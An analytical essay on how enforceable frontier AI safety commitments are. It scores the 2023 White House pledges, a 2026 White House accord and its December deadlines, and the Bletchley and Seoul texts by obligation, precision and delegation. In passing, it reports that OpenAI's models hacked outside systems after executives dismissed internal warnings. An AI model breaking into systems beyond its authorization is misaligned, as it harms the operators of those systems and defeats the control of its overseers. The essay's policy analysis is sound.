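# How precision, obligation and delegation shape the enforceability of frontier AI commitments

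## The three dimensions and how a commitment is scored

Frontier AI commitments are undertakings by frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, to find and limit the dangers of those models. Most concern catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass death or comparably severe harm, such as from a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. The commitments include pledges to governments, policies that the companies wrote for themselves, a European code of practice, and duties under new US state laws.

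Observers disagree about whether these commitments are enforceable, meaning whether someone other than the company can detect a breach, attribute it to that company and impose consequences for it. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) describe developers whose testing and internal governance are so opaque that outsiders find it difficult or impossible to check their safety claims. But they also argue that US negligence law already gives some voluntary commitments force, contrary to the common assumption that such commitments have no enforcement behind them.

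Scholars of international law have long faced a similar problem, since no world police force makes governments keep their treaties. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) proposes a way of describing commitments that does not depend on a central enforcer. It breaks the legal character of a commitment into obligation, precision and delegation.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

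Obligation is how far a commitment binds a party. The strongest commitments are legally binding, and others may judge the party's conduct under general legal rules and procedures. A breach then creates legal responsibility and makes legal remedies available. A party accused of breach also can no longer reply simply that keeping the promise was against its interests. The weakest commitments are texts whose signatories expressly deny any intent to bind themselves. Many commitments fall in between, including most arms control agreements, which let a state withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests.

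Precision is how exactly a commitment states what a party must do, when, and what would count as a breach. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is more precise than "do not drive recklessly." A precise rule can still be less strict than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour and take "drive slowly" to mean ten miles per hour below that. The vague instruction would slow them to 40, but a precise limit of 55 would not change their speed.

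Delegation is how much authority third parties have to interpret a commitment, monitor it, settle disputes or impose penalties. It ranges from a forum for discussion among the parties to a court whose rulings bind them. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, distinguish eight kinds of authority that states delegate, including adjudication, monitoring and enforcement, and research and advice. They add that the extent of a delegation also depends on its legal effect and on how independent the receiving body is.

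Precision, obligation and delegation can vary independently because drafters decide each one separately. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but the parties delegated almost no authority to third parties. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise and expressly non-binding. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans "conspiracies in restraint of trade" in very general words, and courts have spent more than a century working out what the ban covers.

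Vague words work in the Sherman Act because courts decide what they mean. Abbott and colleagues observe that without a court or agency, the actors a vague rule is meant to govern usually interpret it themselves. The meaning of a promise to run "appropriate" safety tests therefore depends on whether a regulator or the company decides what is appropriate.

Precision can limit delegation. At the 1998 conference that created the International Criminal Court, the United States pressed for exact definitions of each crime because it wanted to avoid giving the court broad authority.

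### Levels, and the reasons for choosing soft law

Abbott and colleagues sort agreements into the eight combinations of high and low obligation, precision and delegation, and caution against reading the result as a strict ranking. They give obligation the most weight, then delegation, then precision. They also note that agreements with weak obligation almost never have courts or court-like bodies. Few governments would set up a tribunal to rule on non-binding promises.

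Abbott and Snidal added a middle level in a companion article the same year. They used a capital letter for a high level, a small letter for a moderate one and a dash for a low one, so [O,p,–] describes a binding, moderately precise agreement with little delegation. The dash does not mean complete absence. They illustrated the levels with examples instead of setting formal criteria. For delegation, a consultative body that helps governments bargain is low, a body that gathers substantial information, monitors conduct or gives non-binding arbitration is moderate, and a body with strong judicial or independent administrative power is high. Written in words, and always in the order obligation, precision, delegation, the 1963 test ban's score is high, high, low.

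Hard law scores high on all three dimensions, and soft law is weaker on at least one. Shaffer and Pollack (2010) explain in *Hard vs. Soft Law* that many legal scholars instead call binding rules hard and everything else soft. That simpler division groups a detailed statute that has a well-staffed regulator with a statute that requires "reasonable care" and names nobody to enforce it, although the difference between the two matters a great deal for AI commitments.

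Abbott and Snidal give several reasons for choosing softer commitments. They are easier to reach, because parties haggle less over words that bind them less. They suit uncertain conditions, because parties can act on what they know now and revise the terms as they learn. They also let governments give up less sovereignty and allow compromise among parties that want different things. Goldstein, Kahler and colleagues, in their *Introduction* to the journal issue that carried both articles, accordingly decline to treat harder law as better law. Soft law can also harden over time. Governments adopted a binding but mostly vague convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and two years later added the Montreal Protocol, with precise and elaborate rules.

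Most of these reasons also apply to companies. A developer has no sovereignty to protect, but it wants control over its release dates and trade secrets, and it may honestly fear that a test written into a rule today will be obsolete in a year. Soft commitments also suit a developer that wants credit for a promise without being constrained by it. Abbott and colleagues hold that imprecision in treaties is generally deliberate rather than a drafting failure. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer's reason for being vague is honest or self-serving.

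### Tests for companies

Applying the scale to companies instead of states requires a few changes. Companies are subject to domestic law and working courts, so an ordinary statute can reach the top of the scale, which few treaties do. The third party is also often a contractor rather than an international body. The tests below keep the original logic but are worded for developers.

| Level | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
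|---|---|---|---|
| High | A law or enforceable contract requires the conduct and provides a consequence for breach, and the company cannot release itself. | Two informed outsiders with the same facts would agree on whether the company complied. | An independent body can rule that the company is in breach and impose a penalty or an order. |
| Medium | The company may decline, leave or invoke a broad exception, but the law attaches some consequence to joining or breaking the commitment. | The text settles part of what the company must do and leaves at least one central term to the company's judgment. | A third party can inspect, monitor or give an opinion, and can publish what it finds, but cannot compel anything. |
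| Low | The company can drop or break the commitment, and the law attaches no consequence to the breach itself. | Almost any conduct would fit the words. | The company interprets the commitment and reports on its own conduct. |

The hardest cases to score will involve external assessors (auditors, evaluators or inspectors). Their independence depends on who selects them, who pays them and who gives them access. A commitment scores low on delegation if the assessor needs the company's permission to publish, however expert the assessor is, because the company still controls what outsiders learn.

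### One promise, rewritten

Suppose a developer makes a promise about testing its models for biological-weapon risk before release. In each row of the next table, one dimension rises by one level and the rest of the promise stays the same.

| Change to the promise | Score | What an outsider can check | What an outsider can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company "aims to consider biological risks where appropriate". | low, low, low | Nothing, since doing no tests would fit the words | Nothing specific |
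| It will test every new flagship model, before release, for whether the model helps untrained people plan a biological weapon. | low, medium, low | Whether the company says that it tested | A missing statement, through criticism |
| It adds a method, a pass mark and a deadline. | low, high, low | Whether a report came out on time and shows a pass | A documented broken promise, through criticism or lost custom |
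| An outside laboratory runs the test and may publish the result. | low, high, medium | Whether the result is true | The same, with much better evidence |
| The company signs a government code that it may leave; regulators presume that signatories meet a wider legal duty. | medium, high, medium | The same | A breach, through loss of the presumption |
| A statute makes the test compulsory and bars violators from government contracts, but names nobody to settle disputed cases. | high, high, medium | The same | An undisputed breach, through refusal of contracts |
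| A regulator may demand records, rule on breaches, block a release and impose fines. | high, high, high | The result and the records behind it | A disputed breach as well |

Checking becomes possible at the third row. Suppose the company promises to run a trial for any model it trains with more than 10^26 computing operations. In the trial, at least 100 people without biology training attempt a written planning exercise, half with the model and half with only a search engine. The company also promises to publish the results 14 days before release, and not to release the model if the group using it scores more than 10 percentage points higher than the other group.

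Suppose the company reports a gap of 6 points. Anyone can confirm that the report arrived on time and that 6 is less than 10, but outsiders can't tell whether the company tested a weaker version of the model or discarded a bad run. In the fourth row, the outside laboratory repeats the trial and finds a gap of 13 points. Everyone can then see the breach, but the company can still release the model because the promise is not legally binding.

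The last two rows are somewhat artificial, because legislatures that create a duty usually give courts or an agency power over it. Obligation and delegation therefore tend to rise together more for companies than for states. A statute can still separate them, for instance by creating a duty while barring private lawsuits and assigning no agency to enforce it.

Raising the dimensions in a different order gives different results. If a legislature starts with obligation alone and requires "appropriate measures" against biological risk, the commitment scores high on obligation but low on precision and delegation, and nearly every developer can say that it complies. Adding a regulator and courts raises delegation to high but leaves precision low, as in the Sherman Act. Outsiders can then punish a breach, but they learn what the duty means case by case, after the conduct in question. That is tolerable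 for price-fixing but poorly suited to a harm that society must not suffer even once.

Even the promise in the last row has weaknesses. A company could train a model just under the computing power threshold. It could also use a dangerous model internally, since the promise covers only release. Kierans and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for extended periods. A gap of 10 points might also be far too generous. Abbott and his co-authors leave stringency out of their definition, so a weak rule can score high on every dimension.

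### Compliance and behaviour change

Compliance means that a party did what it promised. Behaviour change is the difference between what it did and what it would have done without the promise. Either can occur without the other. A developer that already ran the 100-person trial on every model can sign the promise and keep it without changing anything. Another developer, which tested none of its last four models, promises to test the next four but tests only three. It has broken its promise, but it may have run three tests that it would not have run otherwise.

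International agreements show the same range. Some demand deep policy changes, as Raustiala (2005) notes in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, while others simply confirm existing policy. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in a 1996 article, reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations* (2007), that high compliance often means states wrote treaties requiring little more than they would have done anyway. Similarly, a company may have kept its promises because they required little change.

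For this reason the useful measure is verifiable behaviour change, meaning a change in conduct that outsiders can observe and that would probably not have happened without the commitment. Whether the commitment caused the change is always an inference. That inference is stronger if the change follows soon after the commitment, if similar companies outside the commitment did not change, and if the new conduct costs money without any obvious commercial return. Even then it is not conclusive, because a rival's accident or a cheaper testing method could produce the same pattern.

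### How a non-binding promise can gain force

A low score on obligation means that breaching the commitment has no legal consequence in itself, though other laws and other people may still impose consequences for it.

Kierans and colleagues develop an approach based on negligence law. US courts consider industry customs and standards when deciding whether a defendant took due care, but a custom does not excuse an unreasonable practice. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's owner in breach of duty for not equipping it with a working radio receiver, although tugs commonly went without one. A receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. On this reasoning, a voluntary standard such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework can help show what a reasonable developer would do. A developer's own promise might serve as similar evidence, since it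 suggests that the company thought the precaution worthwhile and feasible, but breaking the promise would not automatically be negligence.

Negligence lawsuits have serious limits when the harm is catastrophic. Somebody must usually suffer the harm first, then show that the developer's lack of care caused it, using records the developer holds. The damages could also exceed what the company can pay. The threat of a lawsuit may still change conduct in advance, though less so for a harm large enough to bankrupt the defendant many times over.

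Deception law can apply even if no accident has occurred. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. In 2011 it charged Facebook with breaking its privacy promises. The settlement became a binding order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated that order. Securities law similarly protects investors by prohibiting false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with the sale of securities. In both areas, enforceability depends heavily on how precise a statement is. Evidence can disprove a claim such as "We ran this trial on this model," but courts often dismiss "safety is our highest priority" as puffery. A promise about the future is also hard to attack as a lie if the company meant it at the time.

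Contracts can turn a soft text into a hard one. Abbott and colleagues note that the World Bank's internal policies on environmental assessment become legally binding when the Bank writes them into its loan agreements. A government department or a large customer could likewise make a developer's testing promise a term of purchase. The buyer could then sue for breach, but the wider public, who would bear most of the harm from a biological attack, generally could not.

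Markets may also add pressure. Kierans and colleagues report research finding that insurers and credit rating agencies increasingly look at how well nuclear operators govern their risks, not just whether they meet the legal minimum. An insurer that refused to cover untested AI models would in effect be enforcing a promise to test, though it would need reliable information to do so.

Reputation is the most general of these routes and probably the least dependable. The law professor Andrew Guzman (2003) treats formal treaty status, compulsory dispute settlement and monitoring as separate design choices, each of which gives a party more to lose by violating an agreement. One reason, in Shaffer and Pollack's account of the rational-choice literature, is that binding language signals how seriously a party means its promise, so a breach does more damage to its reputation. This implies that a company's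 reputation suffers least when it breaks its most loosely made promises.

### An objection to the framework

Martha Finnemore and Stephen Toope (2001), in *Alternatives to "Legalization"*, call the three-part definition "unnecessarily narrow". They argue that it captures formal texts and tribunals but misses the customs, shared beliefs and ways of reasoning that make people treat something as law. They would rename the phenomenon "legal bureaucratization".

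Finnemore and Toope argue that law often works without precision or delegation. States settle maritime boundaries using "equity", a very loose standard, and outside Europe human rights law influences governments without any compulsory court. They also argue that the dimensions can conflict, because a very detailed rule may deter parties from binding themselves at all.

Finnemore and Toope's main complaint is that Abbott and his co-authors define obligation by its legal effects, and so do not explain why anyone feels bound. Finnemore and Toope attribute this feeling to legitimacy. People are more likely to feel bound by rules that are public, clear, consistent, reasonably stable and possible to obey, that officials themselves follow, and that those subject to them helped to make.

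They had evidence from the other side's journal issue, in which Ellen Lutz and Kathryn Sikkink compared three areas of human rights law in Latin America. Lutz and Sikkink found the least compliance on torture, the most legalized area, and the most on democratic governance, the least legalized. They credited broader social forces, in particular a rapid spread of new norms across the region in the 1970s and 1980s.

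*Response to Finnemore and Toope* (2001) defended the issue's approach. It joked that criticising others' concepts is much easier than building and applying new ones, and argued that the critics had offered no alternative that was broader and still coherent. It also rejected the charge that the approach was static, and asked for a research programme that would fairly test the critics' empirical claims.

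The narrow definition works well for judging what an outsider can detect and punish, because outsiders have to rely on access, wording and legal powers. It works less well for what happens inside a company. Engineers who regard a testing rule as legitimate may refuse to skip the test, or may report a manager who does, and the score would not reflect either response. The Latin American result means that nobody should read a high score as a forecast that the company will keep its word. It does not refute the framework, since Abbott and his co-authors never claimed that more legalization brings more compliance.

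## Company pledges to the White House, 2023 and 2026

Leading AI companies have twice made joint safety pledges to the White House, neither of which has the force of law. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a one-page accord with President Trump.

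### The eight commitments of 2023

The 2023 commitments cover product safety, the security of AI systems and public trust. Several use technical terms. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find out what harm it can do. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A bug bounty is a payment to outsiders who report a flaw. The table rates only precision, because obligation and delegation are the same for all eight commitments.

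| Commitment | What the companies promised | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and external testing for biological, chemical, nuclear, cyber and other risks | Medium: lists the risks but not how much testing is enough |
| Information sharing | Exchange of information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to evade safeguards, with governments and other companies | Medium: calls for a forum but leaves its contents to the members |
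| Weight security | Cybersecurity for unreleased weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on staff access | Medium: names the measures but not their strength |
| Outside reports of flaws | Bounties, contests or prizes, or the inclusion of AI systems in an existing bug bounty | High: the scheme either exists or does not |
| Marking AI content | "Robust" watermarks or records of origin for audio and images, and tools to detect a company's own output | Medium: "robust" has no definition |
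| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities, limits, suitable and unsuitable uses, safety tests and societal risks | Medium: lists topics but not the detail required |
| Research on societal risks | Support for trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and the protection of children | Low: almost any activity would count |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support for work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and for education about AI | Low: almost any activity would count |

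As a whole, the 2023 commitments score low on obligation, medium on precision and low on delegation. A company could drop them without legal consequence, and the White House set up no mechanism to monitor them or report progress to the public. The high mark for outside reports of flaws deserves little weight, because a company could satisfy the wording by offering one small prize.

The scope of the commitments was also uncertain. In July 2023 they applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. A company that trailed the leaders might never have built a model that met this description. The September version instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own most advanced one. Neither version included a way to measure overall power, so a company could argue that a new model wasn't covered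 if it was better at coding but worse at writing.

### How much the companies disclosed

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that the 16 signatories had met their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the text. For example, the commitment on societal risks became four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, takes steps to advance privacy, and takes steps to protect children.

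A company earned a point if its own publications showed that it had done what the excerpt described. The researchers read blog posts, research papers, model documentation, bug bounty pages and safety policies, and used an AI search tool to find more. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and stopped at the end of 2024. That gave 480 judgments, one for each company on each indicator.

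Many of these judgments needed criteria that the companies had never supplied. When scorers disagreed about an indicator, the team developed more specific tests for it, so some of the precision in the results comes from the researchers rather than the pledges.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) were all the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each scored at least 60%. Earlier signatories tended to score higher. Six of the eight commitments had at least one company with full marks, and five had at least one with zero.

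The average score for weight security was unusually low, at 17%, or about 8 of a possible 48 points across three indicators and 16 companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all of those points, and the other 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. This matters for catastrophic risk because a developer could permanently lose control of a dangerous model if its weights were stolen.

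But a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company protected its weights. A company may keep its defences secret to avoid helping thieves, and some signatories mostly do not develop models. Only the commitment on public reporting included a promise to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these limits but defend their method, arguing that the pledges were high-profile, the companies had endorsed transparency, and each company could raise its score by publishing more. Scores can also be too high, since a well-written web page may describe a practice that the company follows badly.

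The study can't show that the pledges caused any of the conduct it records, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of companies that did not sign. The automated searches asked what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, about six months before anyone signed, so some points may reflect older practices. OpenAI, for instance, had outside experts red-team GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Large developers with established safety staff may also have been more likely both to join the Frontier Model Forum and to publish, which could explain the link between membership and high scores.

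Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show it had been met. They also want commitments tailored to what each company does, and accountability measures such as a public report six months after signing. Such a report, which the 2023 signatories did not promise, could help show whether the commitments changed what a company did.

### The accord of September 2026

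The White House calls the 2026 document the Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's preferred term for AI, while the name in the text is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All but xAI had also made the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, among the first to sign in 2023, did not sign the 2026 document.

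The companies signed after a run of AI safety failures that Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called the most alarming yet. OpenAI's models had hacked outside systems, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly urged the industry to slow frontier development.

The accord describes four layers of controls and audits, which Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* set out in turn:

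- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and aim to stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
- An empowered internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
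- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses these safeguards.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of reviewers, and ensures that the company addresses the issues.

This design resembles the way banks organise risk management, but its verbs make the pledge weak. The central sentence of the text, which Trump posted on his social network, Truth Social, begins "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. Connor Martin, a former deputy director of the US committee that screens foreign investment for security risks, examined this wording in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. He wrote that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from one of that committee's agreements, because nobody can prove them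 false. A signatory that never hires an auditor has not broken the pledge, since it may still believe that it should hire one. Reports that the companies had "committed" to the four layers made the text sound firmer than it was.

The word "will" appears only near the end, where the companies promise to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices" on safety. Even this promise could matter, because competitors who agree on how to run their businesses risk breaking antitrust law, and Amodei had asked the government to waive those restrictions for safety work. Martin thinks the president's signature could plausibly signal that federal enforcers would not challenge such cooperation, though he calls this unclear.

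As signed in September, the accord scores low on precision, obligation and delegation. Obligation is easy to score. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Precision is less clear, because the four layers are specific enough about structure that someone could argue for medium. But the text only expresses a belief about what companies should do, which is compatible with almost any conduct.

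The accord calls for an outside auditor but gives that auditor no right to publish, so delegation is low. The government's role is also limited. In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Later that month the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The accord itself, however, provides no penalty for a company that does not report incidents.

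### The December deadlines

On 3 December 2026 the task force met the signatories and agreed dates for parts of the accord. The White House list of participants included SpaceX instead of xAI, another of Elon Musk's companies. Stan (2026) listed five dated items in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The table shows these items and what an outsider could establish after each date.

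| Date | Commitment | What outsiders can check | What stays hidden unless the company discloses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company says it has a team | Whether the team is new, and whether it can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether the company names one | The auditor's fee, access, instructions and findings |
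| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether an announcement appeared on time, and what it contains | Whether work has begun |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Whether the company says it has them | The standards themselves, and whether staff follow them |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord | Whether the company reports a meeting | What the committee saw and concluded |

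Only the roadmap is inherently checkable, because announcing it fulfills the commitment. Outsiders depend on the company to disclose whether it has kept its other commitments. Wang and colleagues encountered the same problem with the 2023 pledges, and the December terms include no general duty to report that would solve it.

The board meeting is the least binding item. The White House statement, quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, said each company "will aim to" have the committee meet. A company that holds no meeting could therefore say that it had aimed to hold one.

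Each company is also due to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards have to be in place, so the auditor may start with little to audit against except the company's own plans. The standards are "internal", which suggests that each company writes its own and that the six companies could have six different minimums. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and still have no audit report a year later.

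The dates make the accord more precise. Previously, a company that had not hired an auditor could say it was still considering how to act on its belief. After 31 December, a company that still has not hired one will have missed a deadline it publicly accepted. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quoted the news site Semafor's judgment that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. That is fair with respect to precision, but obligation and delegation have not changed.

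| Commitment | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments, 2023 | Low | Medium | Low |
| Joint Commitment, as signed on 29 September 2026 | Low | Low | Low |
| Joint Commitment, with the dates of 3 December 2026 | Low | Medium | Low |

Nine weeks of further negotiation brought the accord up to the level of the pledges that companies had made three years earlier, though the two texts have different strengths. The 2023 commitments name more kinds of testing and include public reporting, but have no dates. The accord sets dates and assigns responsibility up to the board, but has little detail on what a model must pass.

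The deadlines may also give companies more occasions to make statements specific enough to be false, such as a claim that an independent auditor has examined their controls. Such a false claim could already violate deception law before the accord.

### A first step, or no step

Defenders of the accord see it as a beginning. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions open. Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start. The accord refers to possible future "laws or regulations", so its signatories have at least acknowledged that firmer rules may follow.

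The case for flexibility is stronger than it may look, because the realistic alternative at federal level was probably no agreement at all. Trump opposes federal AI legislation and Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that technological change and a lack of consensus have made the proposals in an earlier House report obsolete. A loose text that officials can tighten every few weeks avoids some of these problems. The December dates are evidence for this view, since the parties did come back and make the terms more exact.

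Critics reply that making a promise more exact does not make it binding. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin argues that a company will move money, staff and computing power into safety only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as the next dollar spent on capability. The accord does not change that comparison. He cites Anthropic's leaked share-sale filing, which showed an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion. A company in that position is under heavy pressure to keep selling better models, whatever its leaders believe about pacing. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race can reduce the risks.

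Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells AI assessments and would presumably gain from accreditation rules, but the question is a good one because the company will choose and pay its auditor, and the published terms don't require the auditor to have any qualifications.

The weakness of internal teams is that executives can ignore them. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI evidently already had people who could see a problem. The accord rightly calls for an "empowered" team, but the December item requires only that a team exist.

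The critics are right that the accord compels nothing. Whether it is a useful first step depends on what the companies choose to disclose, and they can decide much of that within weeks. A signatory could publish its auditor's name, terms of access and deadline, and let the auditor release its findings without the company's approval. Giving the auditor that freedom would raise the company's delegation score to medium, with no new law.

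Even if all six companies meet every date, the accord may have changed little, because several items describe things that a large developer might already have. The most informative case would be a signatory that had no external safety auditor before September 2026 and hires one by the end of December. Amazon and Microsoft, which did not sign, offer a rough comparison. If they hire similar auditors over the same months, the accord was probably not the main reason the signatory hired one.

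## Summit statements, the Seoul commitments and the Council of Europe convention

Governments have also tried to set international expectations for frontier AI. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 records governments' shared concerns. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, are not binding but set a deadline for publishing a document. The Council of Europe's AI convention, also from 2024, is a treaty that imposes legal duties on the states that join it. The table also includes the most recent international text, the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026.

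| Instrument | Operative words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Governments "resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation" | low, low, low |
| Seoul commitments | Companies will publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit | low, medium, low |
| Council of Europe convention | Each party "shall adopt or maintain measures" to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | high, low, low (once in force) |
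| Dumfries House Principles | AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" | low, low, low |

### The Bletchley Declaration

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

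The declaration requires nothing specific of anyone. Its main verbs are "affirm", "recognise", "encourage" and "resolve", and the word "appropriate" occurs nine times, mostly to leave a decision to whoever has to act. The closest thing to a duty for companies is a sentence encouraging "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about their plans to measure and limit harmful capabilities. A developer that published a single paragraph could say its context required no more. Almost the only statement an outsider could test is that the countries "look forward to meeting again in 2024", and they did meet that year.

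Four major developers made a more concrete promise at the same summit, to let governments test their models before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute this access. The promise had no deadline, so a company that had given no access after almost six months could still say it intended to.

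### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments had a deadline. Each company was to publish its framework "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Britain and South Korea announced the commitments on 21 May 2024 with 16 companies, and four more joined later. The UK government last added names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025.

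AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, divides the text into three outcomes that companies are expected to achieve: managing the risks of their models, holding themselves accountable for doing so, and being suitably open with outsiders. Under the first outcome, each company sets thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable and promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risk below them.

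Taken literally, the promise to stop is stronger than anything in the White House pledges. But the company chooses the threshold, measures the risk and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. It may also withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. The commitments score medium on precision because the publication date is highly precise and the promise to stop is much less so. Obligation is low because the text calls the commitments voluntary, and delegation is low because no outside body has a role in judging whether a company kept them.

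### Who published a framework

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frontier safety policies in 2025. All 12 had signed the Seoul commitments. The table covers all 20 signatories.

| Company | First published framework | Against the February 2025 deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | On time, and before the Seoul summit |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | On time, and before the Seoul summit |
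| Google | May 2024 | On time, days before the Seoul summit |
| Magic | July 2024 | On time |
| Naver | Mid-2024 | On time |
| Amazon | February 2025 | On time |
| G42 | February 2025 | On time |
| Meta | February 2025 | On time |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | On time |
| Cohere | February 2025 | At about the deadline |
| Nvidia | February 2025 | At about the deadline |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final version in August 2025 | Late, unless a draft counts |
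| 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | None in METR's 2025 count | Missed |

xAI is the awkward case. Its draft appeared at about the time of the Paris summit and applied only to future models. The company said it would release a revised version within three months, but missed that date in May 2025 and published the final version on 20 August, about six months after the Seoul deadline. Someone could argue that a draft satisfies a promise to publish a framework. The commitments don't settle the point, and nobody had the authority to rule on it.

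The eight companies in the last row faced no formal consequence. METR may have missed a document or judged that it covered the wrong subject, so their absence from its count doesn't prove that they wrote nothing. Some of the eight may also have doubted that they were building frontier models, but they could have said so publicly by the deadline.

The publication dates are fairly good evidence that the promise changed behaviour. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google add little to this evidence because each already had a framework when it signed. The stronger evidence is that Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia all published their first frameworks in the month of the deadline. It is hard to think of another reason for so many to publish at once. METR's count includes no non-signatories, but this is weaker evidence because companies that were willing to publish may have been more willing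 to sign.

### Why publication is easy to check and proves little

Anyone with an internet connection can check whether a company kept a promise to publish a document by a given date. A reader can see the document's date and whether it concerns severe risks, with little technical skill and no access to the company's models or records. But checking the promise to stop development would require knowing what the company's tests found, whether it ran them properly and what it would have done with a worse result.

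Publishing a policy therefore doesn't show that a company's engineers follow it. Suppose a developer publishes a framework on 9 February that requires a biological-weapons test before every release, then skips the test for a model it releases in April. It has kept its promise to publish, and outsiders can't know that it broke the policy unless the company or an employee tells them. A framework may also just describe what the company was already doing, or set its thresholds so high that no model reaches them for years.

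Still, a published framework gives outsiders something to hold the company to. They can compare it with the company's later statements, notice when the company weakens it, and cite it in a lawsuit over deceptive claims. How well a framework serves these uses depends on its content and quality, which vary a great deal.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. It opened its AI convention for signature on 5 September 2024 and describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. States outside Europe may join.

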